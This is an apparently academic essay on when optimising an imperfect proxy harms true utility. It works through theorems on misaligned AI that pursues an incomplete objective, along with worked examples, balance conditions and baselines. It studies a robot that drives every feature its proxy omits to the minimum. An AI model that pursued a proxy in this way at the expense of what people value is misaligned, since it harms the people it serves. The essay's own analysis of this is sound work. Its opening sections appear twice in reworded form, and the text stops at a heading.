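# When is optimising a proxy harmful, and compared with what?

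## What does the argument against maximising a proxy show?

A proxy is a measurable target that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure. For example, governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare, and people count their steps as a proxy for health. True utility, usually called true reward in machine learning, is how good an outcome is by everything that the people affected, or the designer of a system, care about. A proxy captures only part of true utility, or merely tends to rise and fall with it. A person or machine that maximises the proxy might therefore end up with less true utility than before, and there are now theorems about when that happens.

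Test scores are the standard example. Education is hard to measure, so officials test pupils and hold schools to account for the results. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared US states' own tests, which carry consequences for schools, with a national test that carries few. Over two-year intervals since 2015, leaving out the pandemic, average scores rose by 0.041 standard deviations on the state tests and fell by 0.008 on the national one. Teaching to the test could explain the gap, but the two kinds of test also cover somewhat different material, and the comparison does not settle which explanation is right. The state scores remained of some use, since states that gained more on their own tests tended to gain more on the national test too.

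Publication counts raise a similar worry. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth imagines a university department that measures its research success by the number of papers it publishes. At first the target makes people more productive. Later they stop caring whether a paper is original or significant, and send journals variations of the same paper. Something similar may be happening in research that uses NHANES, a US national health survey. According to *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, the number of papers that tested the same link between an exposure and a health outcome as another paper rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*,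 found large numbers of papers from the same survey that relate one predictor to one disease when the analysis should include several factors. These counts can't separate the effect of pressure to publish from the effect of AI, which has made such papers much easier to write. The duplicates were still under 4% of the survey's papers in 2024.

People usually sum up such cases with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from 1975, was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This is a claim about the measure, not the outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a proxy and a goal can fail. In the simplest, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. An employer who hires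 the applicants with the highest scores on a noisy test will hire some who were lucky, so the hires will, on average, be less good than their scores suggested but still better than applicants picked at random. In the other three, the proxy reaches extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds, an intervention breaks the causal link, or other agents game the metric. Even then, a weaker correlation does not imply a worse result overall, though Manheim and Garrabrant add that extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones.

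Whether a proxy optimiser makes things worse depends on the baseline, which is the state, policy or institution with which one compares it. (A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation.) A school system that optimises for test scores might do worse than an ideal school system but better than the one it replaced. It is easy to mistake a theorem about one baseline for a theorem about another, so each needs to be read with its baseline in mind.

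### The model

Most of the formal argument comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), which describes the state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, other things equal, and each feature has a lower bound. Under a resource constraint, every feature uses up some of a limited budget, so past a certain point, more of one feature means less of another.

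A human wants to maximise true utility but has to work through a robot and cannot write down everything that matters. So the human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features that affect true utility. The others are called the unmentioned features. The robot then changes the world step by step, passing only through states that the budget allows, until it reaches the highest proxy value it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route it takes.

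Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that ranks posts for users. True utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Suppose none of the features can fall below zero. The best state then has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A robot that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.07 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Whether that is a loss depends on where the system started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start it from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly below its starting value, whichever two features go into the proxy.

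### Why the unmentioned features fall

Theorem 1 applies to every case in the model, including the example. If the robot's path settles at a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the robot has settled at a state where some feature the proxy doesn't mention, say diversity, is still above its minimum. The robot could lower diversity slightly. Since every feature uses up budget, this would free resources to spend on a feature the proxy counts, say revenue. The proxy does not depend on diversity, so this trade would raise its value, which means the robot had not reached the maximum. The proxy can therefore be at its maximum only when every unmentioned feature is at its minimum.

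Neth notices that the proof doesn't require the features in the proxy to be valuable themselves, so the result also covers proxies that merely correlate with what matters. If people care only about x, and the robot maximises y because the two have gone together in the past, x still ends at its minimum.

The proof does need the resource constraint, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the model, giving up a little of any unmentioned feature always frees resources that the robot can use to raise the proxy value. Real features often don't work like that. If good teaching raises both test scores and curiosity, a school can't raise scores by making its pupils less curious, and might well lower them. The robot also needs enough control over the world to make every trade that would raise the proxy value. Neth grants that a lack of control might prevent the worst outcomes, but thinks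 it unwise to rely on that.

### From "minimal" to "bad"

Neth sets out the case against maximising proxies in three steps. Maximising a proxy drives all unmentioned features to their minimum. It is bad if all unmentioned features are at their minimum. Therefore, maximising a proxy is bad.

Theorem 1 proves the claim about minimums within the model, but it gives no reason to think that minimums are bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark right after the proof that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example in which it is optimal. Two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5, and a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x. If the proxy is y alone and neither feature can go below zero, the robot puts everything into y and nothing into x. Someone maximising true utility would do the same, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm in this case.

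So the argument needs a further reason why the sacrificed features were worth keeping. Neth proposes conditions on how balanced a good world, or the present one, has to be, which the next section covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a different condition, compactness.

### Theorem 2 and its condition

The condition is that, for any level of true utility u, however low, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u must be compact, ignoring the lower bounds for the moment. Compact here means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own edges and doesn't extend forever in any direction. This means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the natural reason to expect this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some further technical assumptions, the condition holds when the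 benefit of a feature per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

Theorem 2 states that the condition is equivalent to the following claim. For every utility level u, every proxy and every feature the proxy omits, maximising the proxy eventually reduces true utility to u or lower if that feature's lower bound is low enough.

The important direction of the proof extends the reasoning behind Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the feasible states with true utility of at least u has the highest proxy value. If the lower bound allows a feature outside the proxy to be reduced slightly from that state, the robot can use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state with true utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up among states with true utility below u. Conversely, if the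 condition fails, one can construct a proxy and a route along which the robot maximises the proxy while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

A second example from Neth shows more clearly how much depends on the lower bounds. The two features are happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. True utility is highest when both features are about 3.32. The table gives the proxy's optimum for several lower bounds on beauty. The row for 0 is Neth's own case, and the others follow from the same constraint.

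| Lower bound on beauty | Happiness at the proxy's optimum | True utility there | Change from a start at (3, 3) | Change from a start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −6.68 | −4.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

Happiness can never go above about 4.32, however much beauty the robot gives up. Between the second row and the last, the robot gives up ten units of beauty to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

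### Two objections to compactness

The table also illustrates Neth's first objection: Theorem 2 shows what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be. Compactness holds in every row because it doesn't depend on the lower bounds. Yet with a lower bound of 0, a world that starts at (2, 2) is slightly better off after the robot maximises the proxy.

I think this objection succeeds, and one can push it a bit further.

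## What does the argument against maximising a proxy show?

A proxy is a measurable target that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure. For example, governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare, and people use step counts as a proxy for health. True utility, usually called true reward in machine learning, is how good an outcome is by everything that the people affected, or the designer of a system, care about. A proxy captures only part of true utility, or merely tends to rise and fall with it, so maximising the proxy might leave true utility lower than before. There are now theorems about when this happens.

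Test scores are the standard example. Education is hard to measure, so officials test pupils and hold schools to account for the results. In the United States, reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared the states' own tests, which carry consequences for schools, with a national test that carries few. Over two-year intervals since 2015, excluding the pandemic, average scores rose by 0.041 standard deviations on the state tests and fell by 0.008 on the national one. Teaching to the test would produce such a gap, but the two kinds of test also cover somewhat different material, and the comparison does not settle which explanation is right. The state scores still carried some information, since states that gained more on their own tests tended to gain more on the national test too.

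Publication counts raise a similar worry. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), imagines a university department that measures its research success by the number of papers it publishes. The target does some good at first, but later people stop caring whether a paper is original or significant, and send journals variations of the same paper. Something like this may be happening in research that uses NHANES, a US national health survey. According to *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, the number of papers that tested the same link between an exposure and a health outcome as another paper rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*,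 found large numbers of papers from the same survey that relate one predictor to one disease, even though several factors belong in the analysis. AI has also made such papers much easier to write, so these counts can't show how much of the increase comes from pressure to publish. The duplicates were still under 4% of the survey's papers in 2024.

People usually sum up such cases with Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from 1975, was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This is a claim about the measure, and it leaves open whether the outcome gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a proxy and a goal can fail. In the simplest, the proxy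 is just the goal plus random noise. If an employer hires the applicants with the highest scores on a noisy test, some of them will have been lucky, so the hires will on average be less good than their scores suggested, but still better than applicants picked at random. The link can also fail because the proxy reaches extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds, because an intervention breaks the causal connection, or because other agents game the metric. Even then, a weaker correlation does not imply a worse result overall, though Manheim and Garrabrant add that extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones.

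To say that a proxy optimiser does worse, we have to compare it with a baseline, which can be a state, policy or institution. (A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation.) For example, a school system that optimises for test scores might do worse than an ideal school system but better than the one it replaced. It is easy to mistake a theorem about one baseline for a theorem about another.

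### The model

Most of the formal argument goes back to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They describe the state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, other things equal, and each feature has a lower bound. Every feature also uses some of a limited budget of resources, so past a certain point, increasing one feature requires reducing another. The world begins in some starting state.

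A human wants to maximise true utility but has to work through a robot and cannot write down everything that matters. So the human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features that affect true utility. The rest are the unmentioned features. The robot then moves the world towards the highest proxy value it can reach, passing only through states that the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route it takes.

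Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts for users. True utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100, so true utility is highest when all four are at 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, a robot that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.07 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Whether 14.1 is a loss depends on where the system started. In the example, it starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. True utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly, and the eventual loss occurs whichever two features are in the proxy.

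### Why the unmentioned features fall

Theorem 1 generalises the example. If the robot's path settles at some final state, every unmentioned feature sits at its lower bound there.

Suppose the robot has settled at a state where some feature the proxy leaves out, say diversity, is still above its minimum. Every feature uses up budget, so the robot could lower diversity slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts, say revenue. This would raise the proxy, which depends on revenue but not on diversity, so the original state was not the maximum. The proxy can therefore be at its maximum only when every feature it leaves out is at its minimum.

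Neth notices that the proof doesn't require the features in the proxy to be valuable themselves, so the result also covers proxies that merely correlate with what matters. For example, if people care only about x, and the robot maximises y because the two were correlated in the past, x still ends at its minimum.

The proof does need the resource constraint, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the model, giving up a little of any feature the proxy omits always frees resources that the robot can use to raise the proxy. Real features often don't trade off this way. If good teaching raises both test scores and curiosity, a school can't raise scores by making its pupils less curious, and might well lower them. The proof also requires the robot to have enough control over the world to make every trade that would raise the proxy. Neth grants that a lack of control might prevent the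 worst outcomes, but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

### From "minimal" to "bad"

Neth sets out the case against maximising proxies in three steps. Maximising a proxy drives all unmentioned features to their minimum. It is bad if all unmentioned features are at their minimum. Therefore, maximising a proxy is bad.

Theorem 1 supports the claim about minimums within the model, but it gives no reason to think that minimums are bad. Right after the proof, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example where it is optimal. Two features, x and y, are each at least zero and add up to at most 5, and a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x. If the proxy is y alone, the robot puts everything into y and nothing into x, which also maximises true utility.

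So the argument needs a further reason why the sacrificed features were worth keeping. Neth suggests two conditions on how balanced the best world, or the present one, has to be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a different condition, compactness.

### Theorem 2 and its condition

The condition is that, for any level of true utility u, however low, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u must be compact, ignoring the lower bounds. Here, compact means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own edges and does not extend forever in any direction. If you push the world too far in any direction, it therefore becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the natural reason to expect this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some further technical assumptions, the condition holds when the benefit of a feature per unit of resources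 shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

By Theorem 2, the condition holds if and only if the following is true. For every utility level u, every proxy and every feature the proxy omits, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower if that feature's lower bound is low enough.

The important direction of the proof extends the reasoning behind Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. If the lower bound permits slightly reducing a feature of that state that the proxy omits, the freed resources can increase a feature that the proxy includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any feasible state with true utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in states with true utility below u. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is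 a proxy and a route along which the robot maximises the proxy while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Another example from Neth shows more clearly how much depends on the lower bounds. The features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best state has both features at about 3.32. The table gives the proxy's optimum for several lower bounds on beauty. Neth uses a bound of 0, and the other rows follow from the same constraint.

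| Lower bound on beauty | Happiness at the proxy's optimum | True utility there | Change from a start at (3, 3) | Change from a start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −6.68 | −4.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

Happiness cannot exceed about 4.32, however much beauty the robot gives up. When the lower bound on beauty drops from 0 to −10, the robot destroys ten more units of beauty to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

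### Objections to compactness

Compactness holds in every row of the table, since it does not depend on the lower bounds. Yet with a lower bound of 0, a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off after the robot has maximised the wrong thing. Neth concludes that the theorem only shows what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, which they might not be.

This objection seems right, and it can be taken further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human arbitrarily worse off. That cannot happen in a single world with fixed lower bounds, because true utility cannot fall below its value when every feature is at its minimum. "Arbitrarily" only makes sense across a series of worlds whose bounds get lower and lower. How reassuring this is depends on the feature. A paper's significance can't fall below zero, but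 a community's well-being can get very low.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If u is below that limit, every state is worth at least u, so the collection contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint. Without the lower bounds, those states extend downwards without limit. In the happiness and beauty example, one can squeeze true utility into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function of x + y. The ranking of states stays the same and the robot ends up in the same place, but compactness fails. A condition that depends on the choice of scale can hardly explain why proxies go wrong. The theorem still holds, because it is about outcomes that get worse without limit, and there are none on a bounded scale.

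More recently, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a result that doesn't require unbounded utility. It studies proxies that include every feature people care about but weigh them differently than people do. For example, a restaurant agent that is scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might, depending on the weights, serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely. A state is "efficient" if no feature can rise without another falling. Provided that the possible states are bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind lowers true utility to a given level exactly when there is an efficient state that bad. So including everything that matters isn't enough to make a proxy safe. But this is a weaker kind of result than Theorem 2, which covers every incomplete proxy once lower bounds are low enough.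 Cross and colleagues show that bad proxies exist, and say they have not shown that such proxies are likely.

### What the theorems leave open

All of these results concern the end of the process, and none establishes when it comes. The robot in the model could take an afternoon or several centuries to reach its final state, and Neth points out that we can't infer the speed of decline without assuming more about how the robot gets there.

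The theorems don't show what happens on the way to the maximum either. True utility might fall from the first step, or rise for a long time before it falls. In the second case, true utility peaks at some optimisation strength (how hard the robot pursues the proxy). *The scientific game* describes competition among scientists this way. Up to a critical threshold, competition makes them work harder at research, and beyond it they work on their metrics. If there is a peak, someone who stops near it benefits from a proxy that would have been disastrous to maximise. The theorems also assume that the proxy stays fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves find that a human who keeps updating it in small steps can do better.

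In the model, the world changes only when the robot acts, so proxy maximisation can be compared only with the starting state and an ideal that nobody knows how to write down. The model leaves out the editor who would otherwise rank the posts and the committee that would otherwise judge the department's research. Both would also be working from imperfect targets.

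## Can a bad optimum still be better than the alternatives?

People who say that optimising a proxy is bad could mean at least three things: that it leads to a worse state than the best one we could have reached, that it leads to a worse state than the one we started from, or that we shouldn't do it. A hospital might be right to pursue an imperfect target, even one that makes things worse than they were, if all its other options are worse.

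*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Maximising a measure that correlates with a goal doesn't necessarily maximise the goal. But this doesn't mean that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always sets the goal back. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

Neth gives one condition under which maximising a proxy falls short of the best state, and another under which it leads to a state worse than the starting one. Both conditions build on Theorem 1, the result that maximising a proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum, and neither relies on compactness.

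### Worse than the best state

The proxy's optimum falls short of the best state under a condition called Minimal Balance, which requires every feasible state with the highest true utility to have at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy leaves every unmentioned feature at its minimum, so the proxy's optimum cannot be one of the best states.

In the happiness and beauty example, 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither feature can fall below 0. Each extra unit of a feature uses up more of the limit of 20 than the last, so true utility, the sum of the two features, is highest when they are equal. Both are then about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. Beauty is well above 0 in this state, so Minimal Balance holds, and a robot that maximises happiness alone does worse. It reaches about 4.25 happiness and 0 beauty, for a true utility of about 4.25.

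Minimal Balance is easy to believe because it fails only if there is a best possible world in which everything the proxy omits is as low as it can go. The more a proxy omits, the stranger such a world would be. Neth also defends it with an analogy to bargaining, in which the features are people dividing a fixed budget and the proxy represents only some of them. A good settlement would presumably not leave everyone else with nothing. But the analogy assumes that true utility favours balance between features. In the mathematician John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems, the parties maximise the product of their gains, so nobody ends up with nothing if everyone can gain. If true utility is a sum instead, the best state can leave a feature at zero, as in the earlier example where a unit of y was worth twice as much as a unit of x.

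Minimal Balance is so plausible partly because it is weak. To accept it, you only need a view about which states are best, not a ranking of the others. It also leaves open how far the proxy's optimum falls short. A proxy can miss the best state in other ways, for example by including every feature but weighting them wrongly, as Cross and colleagues found.

### Worse than the starting state

Neth grants that a utopian optimum is a lot to ask for, and that improving on the status quo may be what matters. This leads to a stronger condition, Actual Balance, which holds if, for some unmentioned feature, every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. (Neth adds that the feature must start above its minimum, but this follows, because the starting state can't be worse than itself.) By Theorem 1, the feature is at its minimum at the proxy's optimum, so that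 optimum is worse than the starting state.

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. If Actual Balance holds, the starting state is better than any state where all the unmentioned features are at their minimum. A best state is at least as good as the starting state, so no best state has all of those features at their minimum. This is what Minimal Balance requires.

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but the converse is false. A world that starts at (3, 3) is worth 6, so Actual Balance holds and maximising happiness does harm. A world that starts at (2, 2) is worth only 4. Minimal Balance still holds because the best state is the same, but Actual Balance fails, and moving to (4.25, 0) is a small improvement.

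Whether Actual Balance is plausible depends on how good things already are and on whether the features in the proxy can make up for the others. Neth suggests that if the university department's papers had no significance at all, no number of them could make up for it. This is convincing, because the value of an extra paper depends on its significance, and a thousand insignificant papers are worth little more than one. If happiness and beauty worked this way too, so that true utility was x times y, the proxy's optimum would have zero utility, and maximising happiness would be harmful from (2, 2) too, or from any other start with some of both. But if the two add up, a large enough gain in one can make up for the loss of the other. For example, in a school where hardly anyone learns to read, pupils might gain more from an obsessive focus on reading scores than they lose in music and sport.

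Unlike compactness, Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so changing the scale doesn't affect it. Its weakness is that it is almost the same as the conclusion it supports. In the example, the best world without beauty is the proxy's optimum, so to know that Actual Balance holds, you already have to know that this optimum is worse than the start. With more features, the condition can be stronger than the conclusion, because it requires even the best state without the feature to be worse than the start, although the robot might end up in a much worse state than that.

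### Chesterton's fence

Neth supports Actual Balance with the thought that even an imperfect world has reasons for being as it is, so we shouldn't change it drastically when we can't measure everything we value. The usual illustration is Chesterton's fence, which the Society of Gilbert Keith Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces to G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer won't allow this until the first can explain what the fence is for.

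Chesterton's fence is a rule about what to do when you don't understand something, whereas Actual Balance is a claim about how good certain states are. The rule is a good reason to investigate before making a drastic change, but once the reformer has worked out what the fence is for, they may be allowed to remove it.

Chesterton's defence of the rule also relies on the fence having a builder. The fence "did not grow there", as the passage continues in Patheos' *Chesterton's fence*, and whoever put it up thought it would be good for somebody. People chose some unmentioned features deliberately too. If a journal's editors reject papers for lacking originality, that is evidence that originality is worth something. But nobody designed the amount of beauty in the world, or decided how diverse the posts on a social network should be. And a feature that is good for somebody, like a fence that keeps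 the neighbours out, may not be good overall.

The bigger problem is that the appeal works equally well from any starting point. Someone at (2, 2) could say as sincerely as someone at (3, 3) that there are reasons for the way things are, even though Actual Balance is false at (2, 2).

People tend to favour whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers chose between six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord accept that any one result of this kind could easily be explained in other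 ways, but think the evidence as a whole suggests a widespread bias towards the status quo.

They propose a test to correct for this bias. Anyone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity needs to explain why the present amount is the right one. LessWrong's *reversal test* quotes the rationale that only a tiny subset of the possible values can be local optima.

Actual Balance passes this test because it doesn't imply that the present amount of beauty is right. Someone who accepts it can consistently want more beauty, or slightly less. The idea that we should leave things as they are does much worse, because if the present state is probably not a local optimum, some small change would probably improve it, and a proxy might help us find that change.

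### Two measures of loss

Neth measures how bad the proxy's optimum is in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is true utility at the best feasible state minus true utility at the proxy's optimum. Actual proxy loss is true utility at the starting state minus true utility at the proxy's optimum. Minimal Balance ensures that ideal proxy loss is positive, and Actual Balance ensures that actual proxy loss is positive too.

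In the example, ideal proxy loss is about 2.4 wherever the world starts. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), so maximising the proxy helped in the second case. Ideal loss is always at least as large as actual loss, because the best state is at least as good as the start. The difference between them is how much worse the start is than the best state, which does not depend on the proxy.

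Neth uses ideal proxy loss to decide when it is worthwhile to find out what we really value. Suppose that measuring and maximising true utility uses up c units of utility. The net result is the true utility of the best state minus c, which is at least as good as the result of maximising the proxy if and only if c is no greater than ideal proxy loss. In the example, this holds for c up to about 2.4.

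*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives a similar rule. Even a proxy that makes many errors can be justified if a more accurate one would cost more than those errors cost society. For example, an employer might reasonably use a rough test to screen applicants before a more expensive review of those who remain. But on this account, a poor proxy is usually a sign that its designers' interests differ from those of the people they are meant to serve, so the designers have to justify using it.

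Neth's rule leaves out the option of doing nothing. Suppose measuring true utility uses up 2 units of utility. Measuring and maximising it then leaves 4.64, which is more than the 4.25 from maximising the proxy, so someone who followed the rule would measure. But if they started at (3, 3), they already had 6. From there, measuring is better than doing nothing only if it uses up less than 0.64 units. From (2, 2), doing nothing is worse than maximising the proxy, so the rule's limit of 2.4 units is correct.

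The rule is also hard to apply, since you need some idea of how good the best state is before you have done the work to find out. And it requires more of utility than the two balance conditions, which depend only on which states are better than others, or on which are best. This rule needs cost and utility to be measured on the same scale.

### On the way to the optimum

So far we have compared end states, but a robot can stop before it reaches one. At (3, 3), the world uses only 16 of its budget of 20. Suppose the robot spends the remaining 4 on happiness first, and gives up beauty only when it needs more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a robot like this efficient. The table shows the path it takes.

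| Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Change from the start | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Start |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | +0.58 | Peak |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Break-even point |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | −0.83 | |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | −1.75 | Proxy's optimum |

The peak is where true utility is highest. The break-even point is the optimisation strength beyond which the optimised system does worse than the baseline, here the starting state.

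At the peak, the robot has achieved a little under half of the possible rise in happiness, and true utility is only 0.06 below the best possible. After that, each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before (0.42, then 0.17, then 0.08). Even so, the robot achieves 80% of the possible rise in happiness before it reaches the break-even point, and if people stop it there, they are no worse off than when they started. All of the net harm comes from pursuing the last fifth of the rise.

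The break-even point depends on the baseline as well as the path. It would come earlier if the alternative to the robot were worth more than 6. If the robot starts from (2, 2) and the baseline is that starting state, there is no break-even point. An efficient robot raises happiness to 4 while beauty stays at 2, so true utility rises from 4 to a peak of 6, then falls to 4.25, which is still above the baseline.

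Theorem 1 determines only where the path ends. The robot might go from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) in a straight line, giving up beauty from the first step even though it has resources to spare. True utility would then fall steadily from 6 to 4.25, so the peak and the break-even point would both be at the start. The robot might instead raise both features at first and pass through the best state, where true utility would peak at 6.64. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) whichever route the robot takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the human has to guard against the worst possible route, their best option is to switch the robot off immediately.

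Another option is to restrict where the robot can go, for example by setting a floor on beauty. If the floor is 1, Theorem 1 still applies with 1 as the new minimum, so the robot ends at (4.17, 1), worth 5.17. It gives up less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and the loss relative to (3, 3) falls by roughly half. With a floor of 2 there is no loss, and with a floor of 3 the robot ends at the peak. With a floor of 4, happiness can be at most 2, and true utility falls back to 6. Any floor between 2 and 4 therefore leaves the world at least as good as at (3, 3), so the floor doesn't have to be set exactly right.

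They do have to know that beauty matters and be able to tell how much there is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that keeps every feature the proxy leaves out at its starting value. They show that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. But they think such a robot would be difficult to build, because the designer would have to protect a large and unknown set of features. If the designer had a list of those features, they could have put some of them in the proxy.

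### Whether to optimise

Whether someone should optimise the proxy depends on what else they could do. The next table gives the true utility of five options in the example. The robot is efficient, and measuring true utility costs 2.

| Option | From (3, 3) | From (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Maximise happiness | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Maximise happiness but keep beauty at 1 or more | 5.17 | 5.17 |
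| Raise happiness and stop at the peak | 6.58 | 6 |
| Measure and maximise true utility | 4.64 | 4.64 |

From (3, 3), maximising happiness is the worst option in the table, but raising it only as far as the peak is the best. So optimising the proxy to some extent can be right even where Actual Balance holds. From (2, 2), where Actual Balance fails, maximising happiness is still a poor choice if any of the three options below it in the table is available, but it is the right choice if the only alternative is to do nothing.

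Minimal Balance helps even less, because it compares the proxy's optimum with a state that may not be available. Neth thinks that true utility is often intractable, meaning that nobody can write it down and use it to make decisions. In that case, maximising it would take effectively infinite effort, which by Neth's own rule is never worthwhile. A large ideal proxy loss is a good reason to look for something better than the proxy, but not to give up the proxy before finding it.

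A proxy can be called "catastrophic" even when optimising it improves on the starting state. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough is guaranteed to leave true utility at or below a chosen threshold. This definition doesn't refer to the starting state, so with a threshold of 4.25, maximising happiness is catastrophic even from (2, 2), where it makes things better. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do include a baseline in their definition, which is the best a policy could do without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. They find that an AI with suitably limited capabilities can beat this baseline.

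Even the figures for doing nothing rely on the assumption that the world stays as it is. Actual Balance compares the proxy's optimum with the starting state, which might not be the state we get if nobody optimises anything. Suppose that without the robot, happiness and beauty would each fall from 3 to 2. Actual Balance still holds, since the starting state is still worth 6. But the choice is now between 4.25 with the robot and 4 without it, so maximising the proxy is better. An argument against optimising a proxy therefore needs a premise about what would happen otherwise, and neither of Neth's conditions provides one.

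## What should a proxy maximiser be compared with?

Suppose a hospital starts managing its emergency department by a waiting-time target, and someone can score its care out of 100, counting everything that matters to patients. If the staff knew exactly how to use their budget, they could reach 90. Last year they scored 70. More patients are arriving this year, so the score would have fallen to 55 without the target, but it is 60 with it. The hospital could also keep the target and ask senior doctors to check a sample of cases. This would raise the score to 66 before counting the time the checks take away from patients, which lowers it by 3 points, to 63.

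The target therefore leaves care 30 points below the ideal, 10 points below last year, 5 points above what would otherwise have happened and 3 points below the best feasible alternative. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the target is harmful. Economists have argued about which comparison can justify replacing an institution, and philosophers about which one determines whether an action harms someone.

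### The ideal

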